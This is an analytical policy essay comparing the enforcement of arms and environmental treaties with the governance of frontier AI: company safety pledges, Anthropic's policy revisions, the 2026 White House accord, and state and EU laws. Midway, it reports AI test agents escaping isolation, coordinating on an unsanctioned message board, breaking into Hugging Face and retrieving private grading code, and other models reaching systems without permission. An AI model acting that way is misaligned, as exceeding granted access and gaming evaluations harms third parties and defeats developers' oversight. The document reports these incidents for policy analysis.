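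China's government inspected foam factories, shut illegal production sites and prosecuted some of the people responsible. By 2019 global emissions had fallen most of the way back to their earlier level. Other countries did not have to impose trade penalties. The government had little to gain from protecting a few foam makers and could have lost much goodwill.

The treaty has no inspectors of its own, so it depended on scientists who were measuring the air for research. They could measure the global total from far away, but there were too few monitoring stations to find the source of the rest of the increase.

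### Chemical weapons and Syria

The Chemical Weapons Convention has much stronger checks. Members declare their weapons and the factories that handle certain chemicals. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watch weapons being destroyed and visit chemical plants. A member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another country, though no member ever has.

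Like the Montreal Protocol, the treaty restricts trade in some chemicals with countries that have not joined. The American trade association behind Responsible Care lobbied the Senate to ratify the treaty, partly because its members feared losing exports. According to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*, the treaty has 193 members. In 2023 the United States destroyed the last declared stockpile, bringing the total destroyed worldwide to more than 72,000 tonnes.

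This success is partly due to the weapons' limited value. Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, argues that chemical and germ weapons were easier to ban because some powerful countries thought their other weapons worked better. Those countries lost little by accepting a ban, so c was low.

Syria's government valued its chemical weapons more. In August 2013 an attack with sarin, a nerve agent, killed hundreds of people near Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes, and Syria agreed to join the convention under a US-Russian plan. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and by early 2016 the OPCW had confirmed their destruction.

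But Syrian forces continued to use chemical weapons. In April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. A joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW blamed the government. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the renewal of the investigators' mandate. The OPCW's members then gave its staff the power to name those responsible, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. Losing its vote at the OPCW was a trivial penalty for a government fighting a civil war, so P was close to zero even though the inspectors had made q high.

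Syria had given up a large part of its arsenal only because of the threat of air strikes, which came from outside the treaty. President Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and its successors have let inspectors search for what remains. In the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*, the British government welcomed the destruction of 42 munitions in August 2026 and the restoration of Syria's rights. Earlier inspections had apparently missed these munitions.

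A more powerful offender is even harder to punish. In the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* in November 2026, Britain accused Russia of using riot-control agents as weapons in Ukraine. It cited a Ukrainian report whose methods had met the OPCW's standards, and called for the OPCW to identify those responsible. Russia denies using chemical weapons and can veto any penalty the Security Council proposes.

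### A ban without inspectors

The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention and soon afterwards began a vast secret expansion of its germ-weapons programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an organisation that pretended to develop civilian medicines. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. It prepared smallpox for use as a weapon, although the Soviet Union had donated much of the vaccine used to eradicate the disease.

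In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk, and at least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected a leak from the plant, but no inspector could visit the site, and some Western scientists found the official story plausible. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992. By then defectors had described the Soviet germ weapons programme to Western governments.

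Inspectors might not have uncovered it either. The same tanks can grow bacteria for vaccines or for weapons, and a laboratory can grow a dangerous quantity from a tiny sample after the inspectors leave, whereas a chemical arsenal takes up warehouses. Trager instead attributes the missing inspections to governments' belief that germ weapons were less useful in battle than chemical ones, which made them worry less about cheating.

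From 1995 to 2001 the members negotiated a protocol to add compulsory declarations, visits to laboratories and investigations of suspected breaches. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, and the talks collapsed. American officials argued that inspectors would miss cheats while exposing the secrets of drug companies and research into defences against germ weapons. Supporters thought that even imperfect inspections would make cheating riskier. Both sides had a point. Raising q from almost nothing to 10 percent might deter a government that faced a severe penalty, but the treaty only let members complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto and Russia now holds it.

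The treaty has done some good. In its reports on *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), CBW Events, which monitors the negotiations, says that germ weapons have not spread as widely as many people feared, and gives the treaty much of the credit. Trager adds that scientists can't openly admit to working on such weapons. But the Soviet programme shows that the absence of known programmes is weak evidence that none exist.

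### The verification talks in 2026

Members put verification back on the agenda in 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. The group had hoped to finish in December 2025 but ended that session without a final report, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting* (2025). By the end of August 2026, delegates had formally or informally agreed on 93.5 percent of the text. The group's last session opens in Geneva on 7 December, and delegates will have five working days to settle the rest.

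The percentage overstates how close the group is to success. The group works by consensus, so one country can block the whole report, and even the agreed text is provisional until every country accepts the whole. Iran and Russia have raised objections in recent sessions, and the United States has questioned references to "legally-binding" measures. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes another dispute, over exports. Some countries want easier access to biological materials and equipment, while others insist on their right to refuse sales that might help someone make weapons. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who chaired the 2022 conference, warned in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

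Even full agreement on the text would not create an inspectorate. An October 2025 version of the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* recommended another working group, which would develop verification measures and report to a conference due in 2032. It also proposed enlarging the treaty's permanent staff from four people to seven, compared with about 500 at the OPCW.

For now, the UN Secretary-General can send experts to investigate the alleged use of germ weapons, but not their secret production. Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, reports in *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026) that Russia, China, Iran and 15 other countries want the UN to review its 1990 rules for these investigations.

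### What makes a treaty enforceable, and the case of AI

The Montreal Protocol had four advantages. Scientists could detect violations by measuring the air, which raised q. A few companies supplied most of the chemicals, so governments knew whom to watch. Substitutes kept c low, and members were willing to restrict trade with outsiders, which gave P some force. The chemical weapons treaty has good inspections, but its members have struggled to agree on penalties. The germ weapons treaty lacks both good inspections and agreed penalties, so it depends mostly on governments not wanting the weapons.

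Nuclear safeguards have some of the same advantages. A bomb needs about 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and producing either usually takes a large, expensive plant. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) measure the material at declared sites, seal containers and install cameras. The inspectors missed much of Iraq's secret programme before the 1991 Gulf War, and afterwards the agency sought wider powers to look for undeclared sites. North Korea expelled its inspectors, announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and tested a bomb in 2006. Inspectors can warn other governments, which then have to decide whether to act.

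Nuclear institutions also seem to be the leading model for proposals to control catastrophic risks from AI, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. Critics of the comparison object that AI has uses across the economy, that private companies develop it, and that software is hard to detect. Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even where AI and nuclear technology differ, because it shows which nuclear policies would fail for AI.

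The best argument for the comparison is about hardware. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that training the most capable models takes huge data centres full of specialised chips. Many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas nuclear-related goods under export controls each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Belfield proposes an international agency to check each country's regulation of frontier AI. Countries that did not meet its standards could not import advanced chips. The import ban would work like the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions, as long as those countries could not make good enough chips themselves.

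Belfield acknowledges that the plan depends on the largest models needing ever more computing power. Suppose inspectors watch every site with more than 10,000 chips, and a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train. If better methods made training 20 times more efficient, a developer would need only 5,000 chips and could avoid inspection.

Copying is a harder problem. Inspectors may notice when uranium is stolen because its owner has less of it, but a thief can copy a trained model and leave the original untouched, and no inspection of data centres can recover the copies. Running a powerful model for many users still takes a lot of chips, so controls on hardware could partly limit what the thief does with it. But one careless developer could be enough to let the model spread. Safeguards for AI would therefore have to protect models from theft as well as count chips.

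AI also lacks a substitute. Companies that gave up CFCs could sell another refrigerant, but a government that gave up the most powerful AI would have nothing equivalent. It might also suspect its rivals of using an agreement to lock in their own lead. According to a study by Boudreaux and colleagues that Hatz cites, this suspicion led the Soviet Union to reject the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of nuclear technology. Boudreaux and colleagues also argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb.

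Weapons that choose and attack targets without a human operator are already proving hard to restrict, because powerful states want them. Trager expected some of these states to refuse a ban, and suggested letting a few countries keep such weapons if they helped stop the weapons from spreading. In November 2026, after more than ten years of talks, governments agreed to spend two years developing an international instrument on these weapons (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). They have not yet agreed that it will be legally binding.

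## Frontier AI companies' promises and how they have been kept

No treaty limits frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models, or the companies that build them. Many of the precautions these companies take began as voluntary promises, some made to governments and some in their own policies.

### What the companies promised, and who could check

In July 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight commitments from seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed in September. Apple joined in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024). The companies promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, with outside help, and to share what they learned about risks with governments and one another. They also promised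 to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who copies them can run the model.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the wording of the commitments left gaps. The July version covered only models more powerful than any already released, so it did not apply to a company's next model if a competitor had already released one at least as powerful. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best. The White House set up no way to monitor whether companies kept their commitments.

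At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East went further, each promising to decide in advance what level of risk was too severe to accept. Each would publish a framework explaining how it would stay below that level, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not do so. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

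Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first of its kind, in September 2023. The policy committed the company to stronger safeguards against misuse and theft if a model became capable enough to, for example, help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months.

| Promise | What it required | Who could check |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Testing, information sharing, security, public reporting | Anyone, but only from what companies chose to publish |
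| Seoul commitments, 2024 | A published framework, and no model whose risks the company could not control | Anyone could see whether a framework existed; nobody had the job of checking that a company followed it |
| Company safety policies, from 2023 | Stronger safeguards as models became more capable | The company's staff and board, and outsiders it invited |

### Two attempts to keep score

Wang and colleagues turned the White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the commitments' own wording. They looked for evidence in what each of the 16 companies had published about itself by the end of 2024. Scores averaged 53 percent and ranged from 13 percent for Apple to 83 percent for OpenAI. The top six companies were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers.

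The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent. Eleven scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia. A zero means only that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence, and a company may have good reasons to keep its defences secret from thieves. Some signatories hardly develop models, and Apple had had only five months to act. The scores show how little outsiders could verify 17 months after the first companies signed, but not whether the promises changed anyone's behaviour, since companies might have taken the same precautions anyway.

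The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers a wider range of conduct. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, collected public documents and survey answers about nine companies up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas, using 37 indicators that they could weight as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades. One area, "existential safety", concerns a company's preparations for keeping control of AI that could threaten human survival.

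| Company | Overall | Information sharing | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | B− | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | B− | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C− | F |
| Z.ai | D− | D | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D | D− | F |
| xAI | F | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D− | F | F |
| Mistral | F | D− | F | F |

The leading companies did much better at publishing information than at preparing for the worst dangers. Mistral and Z.ai (then called Zhipu AI) both signed the Seoul commitments, but more than a year after the Paris deadline, the Future of Life Institute was still urging them to publish a full framework.

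These grades are expert opinions, so they depend on who is on the panel. Several members are well known for their concern about advanced AI, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The four companies that did not answer the survey also received the four lowest scores, so the index may partly measure willingness to cooperate with the institute. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights. It argued that its customers can add their own safety controls and that outsiders can examine the models.

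The institute wants the index to put reputational pressure on companies. Its chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the survey was already affecting companies' internal discussions, and noted that more than half now took part. But filling in a survey takes little effort, so participation is weak evidence that low grades make companies more careful.

### How the promise to pause changed

A promise to pause is the hardest to keep, because rivals can take a company's customers while it waits. The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). The changelog in the 2026 version shows how the commitments changed.

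| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | First version, with the promise to pause |
| October 2024 | Keeps the promise; allows six months instead of three between full rounds of tests |
| March 2025 | Drops a promise to design the tests for the next danger level before reaching the current one |
| May 2025 | No longer requires "level 3" security to stop theft by sophisticated insiders |
| February 2026 | Drops the promise to pause whatever competitors do |
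| April 2026 | Adds that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should |

Some of the early changes were defensible. Anthropic (2026) admits that it once finished its tests three days after the three-month deadline, and says the extra time allowed better tests. It also relaxed its level 3 requirement to protect models from theft by insiders. It argued that few employees could steal a model, and that the main danger at that level was large numbers of users getting round its safeguards. But it made this change in the same month that it first applied level 3 safeguards to a model. An outside regulator might have accepted Anthropic's reasons, but Anthropic could make the changes without outside approval.

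The February 2026 rewrite went much further. Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead and can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises a delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and it would then wait until it was at least as safe as they were. Neither promise applies if rivals are close behind and one of them is careless.

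The second promise resembles a treaty that takes effect only when everyone has joined. Suppose Anthropic has four serious rivals, each with an 80 percent chance of being able to show that its model is safe. If those chances are independent, there is only about a 41 percent chance that all four can. If any of them cannot, the promise applies only if Anthropic is well ahead.

Anthropic gave several reasons for the rewrite. It had expected tests to show clearly when a model became dangerous, but the results were often ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, for instance, which made it hard to argue that the risk was low but did not prove that it was high. Stronger models were available before longer laboratory studies finished. Governments had acted slowly, and some of the safeguards needed at higher levels might be impossible for one company to build alone.

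Anthropic's other reason for easing its safety commitments was competition. One executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* quotes a company statement blaming "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. In the policy itself, the company adds that if only responsible developers paused, the least careful ones would set the pace.

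The argument against stopping alone is plausible, but it depends on how rivals respond. Suppose five developers each have a 1 percent chance a year of causing a disaster. If one stops and nothing else changes, the total risk falls from about 5 percent to about 4. But if the other four take over its customers and grow faster, and their risk rises to 1.5 percent each, the total becomes about 6 percent. Nobody has good figures for either case, and a company that profits from continuing has a motive to believe that stopping would raise the risk.

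In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. According to the Future of Life Institute, by mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal essay by someone at Anthropic, replies that the company had always been free to revise the policy. Earlier versions had warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Outsiders who read the policy as an unbreakable promise were therefore mistaken. But this also made the promise weakest in a race, when outsiders would most want to rely on it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that the company has largely given up hard commitments and now relies on arguments that it finds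 reasonable.

### What went wrong in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, could attack computer systems. The agents escaped the test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how OpenAI would score the test.

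OpenAI was also a victim. The company said that on 19 July five agents used other agents' work to run commands on its research computers, change the evaluation's settings and retrieve private grading code. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", and California later sued the company over it.

Other companies have had similar failures. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta disclosed that a model had reached beyond its test environment.

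The early promises mostly concerned what companies would do before releasing a model to the public, but these models did their damage during testing. Shortly before the Hugging Face break-in, the AI Safety Index had urged OpenAI to assess a model's risks before using it widely inside the company, rather than afterwards. The victims were third parties who had not agreed to take part in any test, and neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments set a deadline for informing victims.

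Developers also decide which of their models outside testers can access. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests new models before release if the developer agrees. Anthropic did not submit Claude Mythos 5.1, which a legal commentary on Mondaq calls a first for a major model. The institute did test a version of its successor, Mythos 5.2, before release.

The United States relies on similar cooperation. An executive order of June 2026 asks companies to let the government test their most powerful models up to 30 days before release. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that an earlier draft would have allowed up to 90 days. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

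METR's review of Anthropic's risk assessment shows both the value and the limits of voluntary access. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by pursuing goals their developers did not intend. In October METR said its best guess was the same, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training.

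A model that is safe because it is weak may stop being safe when its developer improves it. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

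Anthropic deserves some credit for making this criticism possible. Its 2026 policy provides for outside reviewers who can see far more than the public and publish their disagreements. Few companies in other industries have invited that kind of scrutiny before a disaster. But reviewers can only criticise, so METR could not have required Anthropic to improve its monitoring or to stop using a model in the meantime.

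### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (Trump had ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".) The executives represented Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX. Each company agreed to set up four layers of control:

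- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems
- an internal team that checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems
- an outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The text leaves open the possibility that its measures could become law.

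The accord had no timetable until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on dates. Stan (2026) sets out these dates in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

| Deadline | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a plan for technical controls |
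| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | If possible, have a committee of independent directors check whether the company is keeping to the accord |

Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* quotes the White House as saying the companies will "aim" to hold the board meeting, so even the date for that review is not a firm commitment. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

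The companies will also hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. Starting early could let auditors help improve the standards, but each company will still write its own standards. Responsible Care had the same weakness after it began to require outside audits, and those audits had no clear effect on pollution or accidents.

How much the AI auditors find will depend on what companies let them see. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance for such audits, but the accord does not specify one. The first level corresponds to the best current practice. Brundage and colleagues recommend the second, which gives auditors more access to private information, as the next step for leading developers. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at that level.

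They also propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, with standards subject to government approval. Under the accord, each company chooses its own auditor. Steamboat owners in the 1840s and factory owners in Gujarat had similar freedom, and many of their inspectors and auditors gave them the findings they wanted. An AI auditor with a reputation to protect might behave better, but companies can also choose a lenient one.

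The Cato Institute, which is generally sceptical of regulation, sees the freedom to choose as an advantage because auditors won't need a government licence and can adapt as the technology changes. It also argues that the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection agency, could have grounds to act against a company that breaks its public promises. But it complains that the accord doesn't specify who decides whether controls are strong enough, whether a clean audit protects a company from legal action, or what penalties the government can impose. That vagueness could weaken the accord or let officials punish companies they dislike.

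Another gap is that the accord covers only the companies that signed it. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, although both companies had signed the 2023 commitments. No Chinese or European developer signed. A new company could also become a leading developer without accepting any of the accord's controls.

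Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed a shared standards body that would test models before release. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, had suggested modelling it on FINRA, the body that polices American stockbrokers. In Rubio-Licht (2026), *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology warned that outside testers can't change a company's conduct by themselves. Somebody has to set standards and make companies fix what the testers find. FINRA can fine or expel a broker, but only because the law gives it that power.

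### Why the cheaper promises lasted longer

Frontier AI has some features that helped other industries regulate themselves. A handful of companies build the leading models, so each has a large stake in the industry's reputation and can easily identify the others. Employees move between companies, and several chief executives say publicly that their technology could cause a catastrophe. Governments have threatened new rules often enough to give companies a reason to act first.

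Those advantages matter most for precautions that cost little. Suppose six equal companies share a reputation, and one company's better filters against biological misuse would save the industry $900 million in lost trust. That company's share is $150 million, so it will pay $100 million for the filters even without a penalty. A three-month pause might cost one company $5 billion. The pause would have to save the industry more than $30 billion before the company gained from pausing alone, and even more if rivals used the time to take its customers.

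The record fits this pattern. Anthropic says it could afford its level 3 safeguards and has kept improving them, and some other companies have built similar filters. The promises companies weakened were the ones that might have stopped them from training or releasing a model. Responsible Care also worked best where safety already made business sense.

Competition is the biggest difference between AI and nuclear power. The reactor operators that founded INPO were mostly local monopolies, so a company that shut down a reactor for repairs did not lose its customers to a rival. An AI developer that pauses may lose customers, investors and staff within months. In explaining its 2026 rewrite, Anthropic described almost exactly the race that Han and colleagues modelled, in which each team does better by being unsafe, whatever its rival does.

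Lapses are also hard to detect. The Hugging Face attack became known because it hit another organisation, while METR needed private evidence to discover that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked. The accord's auditors could make lapses more likely to be found, but the accord does not require companies to publish the auditors' reports, so customers may never learn about a failure. The accord also has no penalties of its own, so even if auditors catch every lapse, a company may have little reason to correct those that are expensive to fix.

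The worst outcomes would mainly hurt third parties. A business that uses a model to write software has little reason to switch suppliers because the same model could help a stranger make a weapon. Customers may well punish a developer whose agents steal their data, but they have much less reason to pay for safeguards against a pandemic.

The timing of the promises also fits the regulatory threat model, in which an industry restrains itself just enough to prevent a law. Companies made their first commitments in 2023, when the White House was preparing an executive order on AI. By early 2026 Washington was more interested in economic growth and competition with China, and Anthropic cited that change when it dropped its promise to pause. After the break-ins that summer, companies made new promises. But competition also intensified over these years and the models became far more capable, so the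 threat of law can't explain everything.

Defenders of the promises can fairly reply that when Anthropic published its policy in 2023, no law required developers to test for dangerous abilities, and hardly anyone knew how. The policy gave Anthropic's staff a reason to build safeguards, since they needed them before they could launch a model. Anthropic says its principles helped shape later rules in California, New York and the European Union. Mowshowitz, though a critic of the 2026 rewrite, agrees that the policy led rivals to write frameworks and that American states then put the idea into law. Without several years of voluntary testing, legislators might have had to invent requirements from scratch.

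But governments that adapt private rules can also inherit their gaps, as with recombinant DNA and mail-order DNA. The Future of Life Institute found that several companies had expanded their frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe, but that some of the new versions still lacked measurable limits, independent audits or a clear statement of who could stop a model. A law that requires a company to publish and follow a framework will not fix those gaps if the company can still decide how much risk the framework allows.

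## Binding law for frontier AI: what exists and what is proposed

Since 1 January 2026, California law has required large AI developers to follow their own published safety policies. The requirement comes from the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect that day, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). New York and the European Union have passed laws with similar aims, and a bill in Congress would go further than California's law.

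### The laws already passed

California's SB 53, as archived online by AGORA (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, an amount of computing that only the largest models need. Most of its duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. They must also send the state's emergency office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

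The law calls a risk catastrophic if a model could foreseeably contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without real human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. If a precaution costs $10 million and skipping it counts as one violation, a company saves money by paying the fine, even if it is certain to be caught. Bad publicity may add little deterrence, because the law keeps incident reports and internal risk summaries out of the public record. The law's whistleblower protection may deter companies more, because it lets employees who manage these risks report a serious danger to the attorney general and bars the company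 from punishing them for it.

Legislators weakened the bill before it passed. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists changes that cut the maximum fine from $10 million and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm. As a result, a developer that loses control of a model has to report it as a loss-of-control incident only if somebody dies or is injured. Legislators also dropped a requirement for independent audits.

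The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 injured nobody, so OpenAI may not have had to report it under that category. Another category covers models that deceive their developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

New York's RAISE Act was also softened before it became law. The version legislators first passed would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat offences. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a milder law that resembles California's, though it gives companies less time to report incidents and sets up an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee the companies.

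The EU's AI Act is stricter than either state law. It presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. The European Commission can demand documents, test a model itself and order a company to withdraw it from the European market. For a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion.

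These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines for breaking them until August 2026. Amendments passed in 2026 postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, but left the duties for the largest models in place.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act, largest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Much the same | 10²⁵ operations |
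| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework | Publish and follow a safety framework | Test models, reduce systemic risks, protect against theft |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Enforcer | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
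| Enforcement by early December 2026 | No known case | Takes effect in January 2027 | Fining power four months old |

The two state laws require a company to explain how it judges whether a model is too dangerous, but they leave the hardest decision, where to set the limit, to the company. California's SB 53 also lets a company rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and SB 53 did not prevent it from doing so.

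### When breaking a promise breaks the law

A company's public promise can create a legal duty even if no law required the promise. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the American ban on deceptive business practices. It has to prove only that a company described its safeguards in a way likely to mislead customers about something that matters to them, not that the safeguards are poor.

The FTC has long used this power against companies that break their own privacy policies. It usually can't fine a company for a first deception, but it can obtain an order against the company and seek fines if the company violates that order. Facebook accepted such an order over privacy in 2012, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for breaking it.

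In October 2026 the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer-protection law. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios, and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said the investigation could be costly and could change how it designs its models.

Deception law has two weaknesses as a safety rule. A company can avoid breaking it by promising less, so strict enforcement may make safety policies vaguer. The law also protects only customers, so a company could argue that a false statement about its safeguards against people using its AI to make weapons did not affect anyone's decision to buy.

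California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, also tries to cover third parties. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports two claims. The first is that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about the safety of its testing and by letting its agents enter other organisations' systems. The second is that its unsafe testing is a public nuisance, which in California means something that harms a whole community or many people. The nuisance claim could cover third parties because it does not depend on whether the victims bought anything.

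The state says OpenAI admitted that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also says OpenAI's models reached non-public data on Australian government websites in June. Attorney General Rob Bonta blames a company culture that put growth ahead of safety. OpenAI's spokesperson told CBS News that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major developer has found (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). The company says it has strengthened its safeguards and published its findings. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

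California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once, the total would be $400,000. But courts can count each misleading statement as a separate violation, which is how California won $302 million from Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic implants. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta also wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. Those orders would probably affect the company much more than a small fine.

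The case also shows how hard it is for a state to investigate without a regular inspector. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information". OpenAI says it has cooperated. Either way, four months after the attack, the state was still trying to learn what had happened.

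### What the FRONTIER Act would do

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would give the federal government regular access to this kind of information. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July as H.R. 9925. It would create an Under Secretary for AI Security in the Department of Commerce and divide developers into three tiers, with each tier subject to all the duties of the tiers below it.

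| Tier | Who is in it | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | A public report with each new model; 72 hours to report a serious incident |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years | A published safety framework, a yearly audit, registration, regular reports on internal use |
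| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years | Continuous assessment by a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

The yearly auditor checks whether a company followed its own framework. The verifier, which the bill calls an independent verification organization, checks whether the framework and the company's precautions are good enough. California's law has no equivalent of this second check.

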